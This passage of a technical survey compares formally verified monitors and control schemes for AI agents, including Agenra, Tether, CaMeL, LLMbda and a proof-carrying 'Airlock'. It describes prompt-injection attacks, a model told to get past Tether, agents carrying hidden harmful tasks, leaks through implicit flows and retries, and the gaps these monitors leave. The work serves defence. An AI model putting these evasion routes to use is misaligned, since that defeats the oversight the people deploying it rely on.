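Three kinds of revision always have a simulation: raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For other revisions with finite quotas, Python code generates a candidate relation, and Lean checks both conditions and rejects any candidate that fails them. The proof then extends from the counters to the whole monitor, including labels, approvals and failed calls. It assumes that the agent makes one call at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies.

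Shivakumar and colleagues tested the method on 51 revisions. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all of them and 30 did not. Lean certified all 21 and none of the 30. Sixteen of the certificates came from the three standard kinds of revision, and the other five relied on proposed simulations. Checking a revision took a median of 70 to 142 milliseconds, including checker startup.

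The researchers wrote these revisions, so the result doesn't show how many real changes Lean could certify. They also tried one real change, in which the open-source app builder Dyad raised an agent's free-message quota from five to ten. Lean certified it only for successful messages within one period, because Agenra's model leaves out Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its quota resets.

A policy that preserves all the old sequences can still be unsafe. For example, raising the report task's send quota to two preserves them but also allows a second message to Alice. Agenra's analyser looks for forbidden sequences by trying all combinations of calls and results up to a chosen length, using the same Lean functions that decide live calls. It also checks that at least one run completes the task, since a policy that refuses everything would otherwise pass. For the report task, a search up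 to six events took 0.8 seconds, but a search up to eight visited 12.3 million states and took 154 seconds, so the method suits only short workflows.

### What Python still has to do correctly

None of Agenra's proofs covers its Python code, which has five jobs:

- translating the written policy into the form that Lean uses;
- matching the agent's handles to the values stored in Lean;
- carrying calls and results between the two programs;
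- calling exactly the tool and arguments that Lean approved, and nothing after a refusal;
- keeping the agent from changing the policy or issuing its own approvals.

The last job requires that the agent can't run its own Python in the same process, because Agenra doesn't isolate such code. The application's developers also have to describe each tool's effects correctly. If `Sanitize` leaves a secret in its output, Lean still labels that output Public.

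The checks add little time. In small local tests, workflows of three to five calls took a median of 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with the Lean monitor and 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds with a Python version. Both ranges include the time spent running the tools.

In trials with language models, Agenra showed no security advantage over a simpler guard. Shivakumar and colleagues ran the report task with Agenra, with a guard they had written by hand for that task, and with no guard. Under fixed attacks, an unguarded Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and an unguarded Hermes model in 1 of 20. Either guard reduced both counts to zero. But with or without a guard, Qwen completed the task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs and Hermes in 10, because the attacks distracted the models. In a test with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so that test couldn't show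 any benefit from one.

The trials used an earlier policy that didn't require the message body to come from `Sanitize`. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, this policy allowed five messages whose text came from elsewhere, while the handwritten guard allowed none of them. The current policy blocks all five. The theorems held for both policies because they cover only the rules written in the policy.

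### Tether: working out what a shell command does

Agenra relies on a description of each tool, but no description covers everything a shell command might do. Tether runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep its effects. Sistla and colleagues describe the process in four steps:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system. The command sees the normal files, but its changes go to a temporary folder. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
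2. A tracing program, `strace`, records the command's *system calls*, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file or contact another computer.
3. A component called Isolate translates the system calls into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
4. A policy in Lean allows or denies each action. If it allows all of them, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

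Tether's handling of files resembles Ligatti and colleagues' editing monitor, which holds actions back until the whole sequence is legal. Network requests can't always wait until the command ends, because the command may need the reply to continue. So Tether decides on each request when the command makes it, based on everything the command has done so far.

The policy can use a label for every file. Let σ(f) be the label of file f's contents, and suppose that Public is the lower of two labels. Leaving aside labels on folders, a copy from s to d has the effect

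σ(d) := σ(s)

and an upload of s to an outside computer changes no label but requires σ(s) to be Public. In Sistla and colleagues' example, `servers.csv` is Sensitive and `report.txt` starts as Public:

| Command | Abstract action | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | `uploadNet` | Public | Allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | `copy` | Sensitive | Allow |
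| Upload `report.txt` | `uploadNet` | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command's text couldn't distinguish them. If the agent first copied the data through ten temporary files, each copy would pass on the label, and the label-based rule would still deny the upload.

Tether also keeps a label for the language model's context. When a command prints a file, the model can read it, so the context and anything the model writes afterwards take on the file's label. Copying a file doesn't change the context's label, because the contents never reach the model. An agent can therefore move a sensitive file and still upload a public one, which a ban on all uploads after any sensitive read would prevent.

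System calls show which files a process opened but not how it used them. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate assumes the script copied the data, even if it wrote only the word "done". This can cause false alarms but avoids missing a real copy.

### Proofs about the policy and tests of the translation

Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of every policy in Tether's language:

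- Adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial.
- If one policy requires another, no rule in the first can bypass the second.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action changes no labels and grants no privileges.

A company also needs to know what its own policy guarantees. It can describe a bad state, such as "the model's context contains Secret data", and try to prove that no allowed sequence of actions leads there:

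∀ sequences a: ¬bad(state after a)

A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it. If the property is false, the language model looks for a sequence that reaches the bad state, and Lean confirms that the sequence reaches it.

The policy for Tether's experiments has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for it, over sequences of any length:

1. Secret data never enters the model's context if none was there at the start.
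2. Once the model has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can't gain extra privileges.
3. Nothing changes a protected system file unless the policy exempts that file.
4. Once the model has seen such data, it can't change any protected file except caches, even an exempt one.
5. Secret data stays on local computers, and Sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services.
6. Nothing goes to a blocked host.
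7. If the task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent contacts no others apart from local computers and the application's services.

These theorems are about abstract actions. If Isolate misses a copy, the file keeps its old label and the policy may allow an upload it should deny. Isolate has no proof, so the researchers tested it much as AWS tests Cedar. A program generates a random series of file operations and works out the correct abstract actions directly. It also turns the series into a shell script, choosing at random among the many ways Linux can move data. Tether runs the script, and the test compares the resulting decisions and final labels with those produced by the correct abstract actions.

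The researchers also told a language model to get past Tether in a small artificial environment. The model succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers fixed the gaps it found. The final test covered ten tasks, with up to fifteen rounds each. It suggests that any remaining gaps are harder to find, but it can't prove that there are none.

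### Tether on recorded attacks

Sistla and colleagues replayed recordings from two benchmarks in which agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a hidden harmful task. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration and LinuxArena covers software development in production environments. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions:

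| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
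| | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

On LinuxArena, the language model with the policy missed only two attacks and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether. Tether's advantage was much larger on MonitoringBenchHonest.

The table includes only recordings that Sistla and colleagues call in scope, where every action runs in the foreground and has effects that Tether can model. This excludes behaviour that Tether can't track, such as a process that keeps running in the background after its command ends, or data that passes through a database. It also excludes behaviour that is harmful only because of its content. Tether can't check whether content is harmful, so it wouldn't detect an agent that inserts harmful code into a file it has permission to edit.

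The researchers estimate that 28.2 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest's recordings and 22.1 percent of LinuxArena's require a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. In a further 36.3 and 71.5 percent respectively, a stricter policy could detect the use of a background process or database and block it or ask the user. Blocking all such actions would also stop much legitimate work. The perfect score therefore applies only to the part of each benchmark that the researchers selected because Tether can handle it.

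The false-alarm rates may also be lower than they would be on new tasks. Sistla and colleagues developed the policy with a language model and repeatedly tested it on recordings from the benchmarks until it stopped blocking too much harmless work. They also set each task's labels and permitted hosts from its description, without using any information about the hidden attacks.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files and 7 from contact with undeclared hosts. A company might want to know about many of these 57. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search through every folder, which opens secret files even if it prints nothing from them.

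Sistla and colleagues don't measure how much time Tether adds to a command. They say that `strace` is known to be slow and that it slowed their experiments, and they suggest using a faster tracer. They also suggest that a busy service could run the policy in Rust and test it against the Lean version, as AWS does with Cedar. That would save time, but the proved policy would no longer be the one that runs.

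### CaMeL and the branch that a program doesn't take

Agenra and Tether let the language model choose its next action after it has read untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the model plan its actions beforehand. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the plan calls for it. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, policies written as Python functions check these records.

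The invoice-paying assistant's plan might extract an amount from an invoice and pass it to `pay`. An instruction hidden in the invoice could change the amount, but it couldn't add a call that sends mail. The policy for `pay` can check where the amount came from.

Shivakumar and colleagues implemented the report task on both Agenra and CaMeL's policy engine, and the two versions made the same decisions in all 416 test cases. The CaMeL version needed its own code to count sends and remember Alice's address, with thirteen branches compared with Agenra's three. CaMeL can therefore enforce everything Agenra does in this task, but Agenra's counting is part of the declared policy, where Lean can check a revision.

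CaMeL has no proof that its records are complete. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that restricted Python keeps features, such as exceptions, that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and proposes a purpose-built language instead. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a concrete gap. It is a version of an example from the 1970s, which for the assistant's bank balance could look like this:

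```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 10000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
```

At the end, `rich` is true exactly when the balance is over 10,000, so it should be secret. Suppose the balance is 20,000. The third line changes `tmp`, and the interpreter marks it as secret. The last line then does nothing because `tmp` is false. CaMeL marks a variable only when the program assigns to it, so `rich` stays public and a later message may depend on it.

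A system can prevent this by forbidding a program to change public data while acting on a secret condition. The third line would then stop the run, because `tmp` is public and the condition depends on the balance. Anyone who sees the run stop still learns that the balance is over 10,000, but that is only one bit. CaMeL also reveals such a bit when a policy blocks a plan, and its retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks secrets. Each retry can therefore reveal another bit, and enough retries could reveal the whole balance.

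### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which the retry loop, the model's conversations and the code it writes are all part of one program. Its interpreter is written in Lean. Every value has a label, and each step of the program passes labels on. The interpreter also keeps a label for the conditions that led to the current step.

Each conversation with the language model has one label, which combines the labels of all the messages sent to it. The model's replies take that label, and the interpreter runs any code in them under the same label, so the code can't produce anything less restricted. If a secret condition triggers a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program before the message is sent.

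If an agent read one untrusted e-mail, it would soon have an untrusted label on everything. LLMbda therefore has commands to copy a conversation, clear it, and discard the copy. The agent can read the e-mail in a separate conversation and extract one labelled value, which keeps the untrusted label off its main conversation. CaMeL builds this separation into its design, whereas an LLMbda program can arrange it as the task requires.

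The main theorem is about secrecy and compares the probabilities of outcomes. Take two starting states that differ only in secret data, and let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that they lead to a publicly visible outcome q. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or the interpreter stops them. The theorem guarantees a function ω for which:

μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σω(q) ≤ 1

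Suppose the assistant tells a supplier "Friday" with probability 0.6 and "Monday" with probability 0.4 when the balance is high. When the balance is low, it says "Friday" with probability 0.5 and "Monday" with probability 0.4, and stops with probability 0.1. The theorem permits this, since ω can be 0.6 for "Friday" and 0.4 for "Monday". If the low-balance probabilities were instead 0.5 and 0.5, ω would have to be at least 0.6 for "Friday" and 0.5 for "Monday". These add up to 1.1, which is more than 1, so no LLMbda program can behave this way if the balance is labeled secret and the message is public.

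If both programs always finish, the visible probabilities must be equal, and the supplier learns nothing about the balance. Otherwise the two distributions can differ by at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.05 in the permitted example.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which replaces every computation that depends on a secret with an empty value. This gives the same probabilities for both starting states because it never uses the secret. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

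The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including code that a language model writes during the run. The request to the language model is the only part of the interpreter that Lean can't reason about, because it goes over the network. The proofs treat the model as an arbitrary source of replies and don't assume it is honest. A separate theorem shows that the interpreter produces outcomes with the probabilities that LLMbda's definition gives. This theorem assumes that the model draws each reply independently from a fixed distribution for the conversation so far.

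Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying the amount in an invoice. LLMbda's `endorse` command relabels such data as trusted. A second theorem guarantees that using it never weakens the protection of secrets, but the theorem does not protect against a planner that endorses the wrong data.

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first practises its plan in an artificial environment, where errors can't bring in untrusted text, and then runs it once on the real task. They ran each of 16 tasks three times and compared Randori with CaMeL:

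| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 (75%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 of 48 (67%) | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 of 48 (38%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |

The margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more because there are only 16 different tasks. Part of Randori's result comes from `endorse`, since MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 tasks without it instead of 31.

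Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded across three language models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Randori had endorsed the file's contents, and without `endorse` the attack failed. The low number of successes is weak evidence of the proofs' value. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the plan would never contain the tool the attacker needs. In the remaining third, CaMeL without policy checks resisted all 141 attacks with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5.

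Randori's bank account and files were also part of the LLMbda program. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that the calculus doesn't yet describe exchanges with real outside tools, so a company would have to trust the code that connects it to those tools.

### Tool calls, system calls and program steps

The three systems observe an agent at different points, which determines what they have to assume about the data:

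| System | What it intercepts | What it assumes about data | What has no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenra | Calls to declared tools | A result is as confidential as its inputs, unless a trusted tool lowers the label | The Python code and the descriptions of the tools |
| Tether | System calls and network requests | Whatever a process writes may contain everything it has read | Isolate, the tracer, the proxy and the operating system |
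| LLMbda | Each step of a program in its own language | A reply may depend on everything in the conversation | The connection to the language model and to real tools |

Only LLMbda has a theorem that compares runs with different secrets. Agenra's main confidentiality theorem states that no outside message contains data derived from a confidential source, except through a trusted tool such as `Sanitize`. Tether's invariants similarly track data through recorded actions. Neither rules out an agent revealing a secret through which permitted action it takes or when it takes it.

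Agenra fits the invoice-paying assistant best if the assistant acts only through tools such as `pay` and `send_mail`. It can limit the number of payments and require each account number to come from the supplier register. Tether would detect a payment only as data sent to the bank's computer. It couldn't enforce a limit of ten payments because its language has no counters yet, though Sistla and colleagues suggest adding them.

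If the assistant also needs a shell, Agenra could check whether it may use the shell, and Tether could check what each command does. The company would then have to block the bank's address in Tether's policy. Otherwise, a script could contact the bank directly and make payments that Agenra never counts. LLMbda would cover the assistant's own reasoning about secret data, but the company would have to rewrite the assistant in a language that few programmers know and language models haven't seen in training.

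## Requiring a proof with every tool call

Agenra and Tether determine for themselves whether a request obeys the policy, so they can enforce only rules they can compute. A monitor can instead require the requester to prove that the request is safe, so that the monitor only has to check the proof. Researchers developed this approach in the 1990s for untrusted code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies it to agents' tool calls.

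### Proofs attached to code and requests

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considered a computer that receives a machine-code program from an untrusted source. A digital signature shows who wrote the program, but even trusted authors make mistakes. In his scheme, the receiver publishes a safety policy, and the producer proves that the program obeys it. The receiver checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without further tests.

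The statement that needs a proof is the program's *verification condition*. Both sides compute it from the program's text by working backwards from what must be true at the end. Suppose that `total` may be at most 5,000 after the instruction `total := total + amount`. Then this must hold before the instruction:

total + amount ≤ 5,000

This is the instruction's *weakest precondition*, the least demanding condition that guarantees the result. For an instruction that reads memory, the method adds the requirement that the program may read that address. At a branch, it combines the conditions for both paths. Each loop also needs an invariant. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised assembly function that adds up the numbers in a list, and the proof shows that it reads only permitted memory.

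The receiver recomputes the condition so that nobody can attach a correct proof of an easier statement. If somebody alters the program or the proof in transit, the check normally fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe, so the method needs no cryptography. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already used the method for programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. Necula reports that network filters built this way were faster than similar filters built with other techniques.

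Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-carrying authentication*, required proofs for access requests, an approach now usually called *proof-carrying authorisation*. Their logic can make statements about all predicates, so a few basic rules can derive the specific rules of many applications. But no algorithm can find a proof of every true statement in such a logic, so the client must construct the proof and the server only checks it. Bauer, Schneider and Felten, in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, used this idea to build a system for web pages.

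### A contract between a family and a travel agency

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two parties sign a formal contract with three *clauses*, which must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
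- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The contract also has a *goal*, which is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the agency receives the family's 300-euro deposit. If the consulate refuses the visa or thirty days pass, the family gets the deposit back.

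A program called the *Airlock* stands between the agent and its tools. It keeps the agent in a sandbox and holds the deposit and the passport. With each tool call, the agent submits a proof in Lean. The Airlock forms the statement that the proof must establish, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can correct the proof or try another call. The software is open, and both parties can verify which version is running before they sign.

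To form the statement, the Airlock needs a model of each tool. The model D(s, s′) describes which states s′ may occur during or after a call that starts in state s. It must include everything the outside service might do and any relevant changes that other people might cause. The Airlock also needs a function View(s) that gives the part of a state the agent can see, which here is everything except the passport's contents.

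No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties appoint an *expert*. In this contract, the expert is a particular language model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records the rating, and the contract treats it as true.

### Deriving the statement for one booking

Suppose the agent wants to book hotel h for one night at a cost of at most q euros, including fees. A simple model of the booking tool, in the style of Ciliberto and colleagues' model for payments, allows three kinds of state:

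1. Nothing has changed yet.
2. The Airlock has added q to the amount spent, but the hotel hasn't confirmed.
3. The Airlock has added q, and the hotel has confirmed the booking.

If the hotel refuses, the state remains as in the second case. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies all three clauses. The weakest precondition of the call is:

(∃s′: D(s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′: D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

The first half requires the model to allow at least one state. Without this requirement, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass, because "every possible state satisfies the clauses" is true when there are no possible states. (Moon and Varshney's rule about an always empty list was trivially true for the same reason.) The booking tool meets the requirement because "nothing has changed yet" is always possible.

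The second half covers all three cases. Assume that the clauses hold before the call. They still hold if nothing changes. Once the Airlock has added q, the total must still be within the budget. Once the hotel has confirmed, its rating must also be at least 7. The call never sends the passport anywhere, so the weakest precondition reduces to:

spent + q ≤ 2,000 ∧ rating(h) ≥ 7

The agent knows only the view v, so it has to prove this for every state that v doesn't rule out:

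∀s: (the contract is active in s ∧ View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) ⇒ (spent + q ≤ 2,000 ∧ rating(h) ≥ 7)

Here v shows both the amount spent and the rating, so the proof is simple arithmetic. If v did not show the amount spent, the agent would have to allow for having already spent all 2,000 euros, and could never prove that another booking was safe.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a session in which the agent repeatedly tries to break it:

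| Call | What the agent has to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros | 260 ≤ 2,000, and a rating of at least 7 | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
| Book Hotel Aurora for 900 euros | 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address from an e-mail | The contract approves this recipient | Rejected |
| Claim the 300 euros while the visa is pending | Three nights booked and a visa granted | Rejected |

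The Belvedere pays the agency a commission. After the first rejection, the agent asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher one, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5. A second attempt to book would fail because it would require a proof that 5 ≥ 7.

The e-mail claims to come from the visa office and is a prompt injection. The Airlock rejects both calls only because they have no valid proof. It doesn't detect the attack and has no information about the commission. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family for approval.

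### What happens while the agent writes a proof

The world can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock repeatedly runs a *control step* between tool calls. Each step reads the current state and then waits, corrects a problem, or ends the contract. When the agent submits a call, it states which view it used and how many control steps may pass before the call runs. Its proof must cover every state those steps could lead to. If more steps pass, or another tool call runs first, the agent has to start again from a newer view.

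The control step has to act before a clause fails. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract for cloud computing in which the agent's jobs keep adding to the bill. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 10 minutes. The clause then reserves 20 euros for stopping them, and the agent can't spend this money. Before the control step waits for 5 minutes, it checks that:

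bill + 2 × (5 + 10) ≤ 1,000

If the bill is above 970 euros, it stops the jobs instead of waiting. A shield uses the same lookahead when it keeps a valve closed because it couldn't close it again in time.

The same approach makes some deadlines enforceable, even though a monitor can't prevent time from passing. The Airlock can ensure that a contract doesn't stay open for more than thirty days, because it can close the contract itself and start early enough to finish in time.

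### The commitment and completion theorems

The commitment theorem states that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, including while a tool is running. It covers every possible sequence of requests and proofs from the agent. It has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- Each tool's model includes every state that can occur during or after a permitted call.
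- The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and it never breaks them afterwards.
- The Airlock follows its algorithm and runs exactly the call that the proof is about.

The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. By assumption, each control step preserves them. For each tool call, the agent has proved that every state in the model satisfies them, and the model includes every state that can occur.

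The completion theorem concerns contracts with a goal and an agreed way to end. Under the same assumptions, and if only the Airlock's own procedures can change the contract's status, such a contract ends in at most one of three ways:

- It never starts, because the conditions for starting weren't met.
- The Airlock carries out the agreed settlement, and the goal held when it began to do so.
- The Airlock carries out the agreed termination after a control step has found a reason for it.

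If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever reach the goal, or that the bank will complete the transfer to the agency.

Ciliberto and colleagues provide definitions and checked proofs in Lean. The proofs show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of a particular bank or hotel. The paper reports no experiments with live agents and gives no times for finding or checking proofs. The travel session is only an illustration, with simplified proof scripts. So nobody has shown that an agent could complete such a session with a reasonable amount of time and computation.

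### From the Airlock's records to actual charges

The commitment theorem is about the amount in the Airlock's records, but the family cares about what hotels actually charge. A further theorem covers the outside world and needs three more conditions:

- *Fidelity:* the records must remain a correct description of the world.
- *Adequacy:* whenever correct records satisfy the clauses, the world must be safe in the sense that the parties intended.
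- *Isolation:* the agent must have no way to affect the world except through the Airlock.

Isolation combines Anderson's requirements that the monitor always be invoked and that it be tamper-proof. It also lets the parties check the tool models without considering which agent will use them. Even with isolation, if the agent's language model runs on another company's computers, that company receives everything the agent sees.

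A payment ledger shows how the parties can establish fidelity. The Airlock gives the payment provider an instruction for each purchase, with a limit on what the merchant can charge. For each instruction, the records must satisfy:

amount charged ≤ limit at the provider ≤ limit in the Airlock's ledger

To ensure the second inequality, the Airlock enters each limit in its ledger before it sends the instruction, and never removes or lowers an entry. If it waited for a receipt, a merchant could charge the account before the ledger showed anything. Adding up all the instructions gives:

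total charged ≤ total in the ledger ≤ 2,000

This bound still holds after the contract closes, even if some hotels charge the account later, as long as nobody can issue new instructions.

The first inequality depends on the provider refusing every charge above the limit. If the provider lets merchants exceed the limit by a certain amount, the Airlock has to include that amount in the ledger. The family and the agency can look for evidence that the provider enforces the limit, but they can't prove it from the Airlock's code.

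Bookings have a similar problem. A digital signature can show that a booking service sent a confirmation, but the hotel might still cancel the booking. If the contract's goal requires only a confirmation, the agency could collect its 300 euros for a booking that no longer exists. To rule this out, the parties need the hotel to commit to holding the room until a certain time, and settlement has to begin before then.

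Establishing such conditions separately for every contract would be a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for common services. A payment module would contain the tools, their models and the proofs about the ledger, and contracts with different budgets could all use it. If two modules run together, somebody still has to check that neither violates the assumptions behind the other's proofs.

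### Rules that a policy engine can't decide

The Airlock can accept calls under rules that no policy engine could decide at the time of the call, but the travel budget isn't a good example of such a rule. Ciliberto and colleagues compare the Airlock with an engine that allows at most 600 euros per night. That engine would refuse a first night at 900 euros, even if the other two nights cost 500 each and the total was 1,900. But an engine that kept a running total, as Dogwood's spending limit does, would accept all three bookings. The Airlock's advantage here is that it derives the correct inequality from the clause and the tool's model, so nobody has to write it as a separate policy.

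The advantage is greater when the request contains a program, such as the function `f` that computes how much the payment library should pay on each invoice. Findler and Felleisen's wrappers can only test each amount as `f` returns it. But if the assistant writes an `f` that always returns the smaller of 500 and some non-negative number, the assistant can easily prove that the amount is between 0 and 500 for every invoice number. The Airlock could check that proof before passing `f` to the library. It would also have to ensure that the code that runs behaves like the definition in the proof.

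This is consistent with the earlier results about what monitors can compute, because the Airlock enforces the rule "every call has a valid proof", which an algorithm can decide. That rule is stricter than the clauses, since a call may be safe even if the agent can't prove it.

Ciliberto and colleagues show that if no algorithm can decide the required statements, any safe policy engine must refuse some calls for which a true statement exists. If someone has proved a policy safe, the agent can turn that proof into a proof for each call the policy permits. The Airlock can therefore allow everything that a proven policy allows, and sometimes more. Its clauses are still conditions on individual states. A state can include the history of the run, but the clauses can't express secrecy in general.

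### What the agent and the parties have to provide

The agent has to find the proofs. Lean can prove simple arithmetic automatically, as in the hotel bookings. For harder statements, the agent may need a separate theorem-proving model, and it must have the proof before the permitted number of control steps has passed. The agent can ask for more steps, but then it has to prove that the call is safe in more possible states.

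Some safe calls will fail even if the agent is good at finding proofs. Suppose the invoice-paying assistant has 500 euros left in its budget, and the bank may add a fee of up to 15 euros. The assistant can't pay 490 euros, even though the bank might have charged only 2. Reservations can have the same effect. If the Aurora never answers the request for a 900-euro room, the Airlock has to keep that amount in its ledger in case the hotel charges it later. The agent then has only 1,100 euros left for all three nights.

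These refusals depend on the tool models. If a model omits something the tool can do, the theorem no longer applies. If it allows too much, the agent can't prove anything useful. For example, if the model lets the hotel charge any amount, the agent can't prove that a booking satisfies the budget clause.

The expert is another weak point. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the language model that serves as the expert. Recording the first answer prevents the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets the rating it needs, but also preserves any mistake in that answer. The clause about ratings guarantees only that the expert gave the hotel at least a 7. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing experts on difficult and deliberately misleading examples before the parties sign.

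### Checking a whole plan before it runs

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes verifying all of the agent's steps in advance. A language model writes a complete plan in a restricted format, and a verifier checks the plan before an interpreter runs it. The model writes the plan before seeing any tool results, which it refers to by names such as `emails_fetched`, so an instruction hidden in an e-mail can't add a step. CaMeL's plans have the same protection, but CaMeL checks its policies before each tool call instead of verifying the whole plan first.

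The plan can still be harmful, because a malicious tool description might have influenced it. In one of Meijer's examples, the description of a mail-reading tool contains an instruction to send summaries of all messages to an outsider. The company's policy forbids any flow of data from the mailbox to an outside address. A program that analyses code can find this flow in the plan and reject the plan before the agent reads any mail.

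The specification also has to state what must not change. In another example, a user wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model plans to delete `*.txt` because that takes fewer steps. This plan satisfies the condition that both files must be gone afterwards. Meijer therefore adds a *frame condition*, which requires all other files to remain, so the plan fails verification.

Meijer's argument that runtime monitoring detects violations only after they occur applies to monitors that read logs. A monitor that checks each call before it runs could also stop the mail to the outsider. Meijer keeps some runtime checks for conditions that are hard to prove in advance. He gives no measurements of his design and notes that nobody has formally measured how planning all tool calls first affects an agent's performance.

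The two designs differ most when a tool returns something unexpected. If the Aurora replies that it has no rooms, an agent under Meijer's design can book another hotel only if the plan already contains a step for this case. Meijer doesn't describe what happens otherwise. The model could write a new plan, which the verifier would have to check. But if the model read the hotel's reply first, an instruction hidden in that reply could influence the new plan.

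With the Airlock, the agent reads the reply, chooses another hotel and proves that the new booking satisfies the clauses. It doesn't need to plan for a refusal in advance, because the tool's model already includes one. A hidden instruction in the reply could still persuade the agent to book an unnecessarily expensive hotel with a rating of 7, but it couldn't make the agent exceed the budget.

Neither design guarantees anything if a tool behaves in a way that its description excludes. If the provider lets the Aurora charge 1,200 euros for a booking with a limit of 900, the agent's proof did not cover that outcome. A verified plan would have the same problem, because its proof also relies on the tools' descriptions.

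One advantage of checking the whole plan over checking single calls is that it can catch a budget shortfall before the agent books anything. Under the travel contract, the agent could spend 1,900 euros on the first two nights and have only 100 left for the third. The Airlock would accept both bookings because they satisfy all the clauses. The family would get its deposit back at the deadline but might still have to pay for two nights of a trip it couldn't take. If the prices were known in advance, a verifier could reject a plan that left too little for the third night. With the Airlock, the parties could add a clause that reserves some money for each unbooked night, as the cloud contract does for stopping the jobs.

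## Errors that proofs do not catch, and the work of writing specifications

The Airlock's guarantee depends on four assumptions, and every other system described so far has a similar list. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, investigated how such assumptions fail in practice. They examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both written in Coq. They read the code, ran it with simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

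| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unproved code for communication | 5 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Unproved code for disk operations | 3 | A server deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one |
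| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | A server crashed when another server had fallen far behind |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

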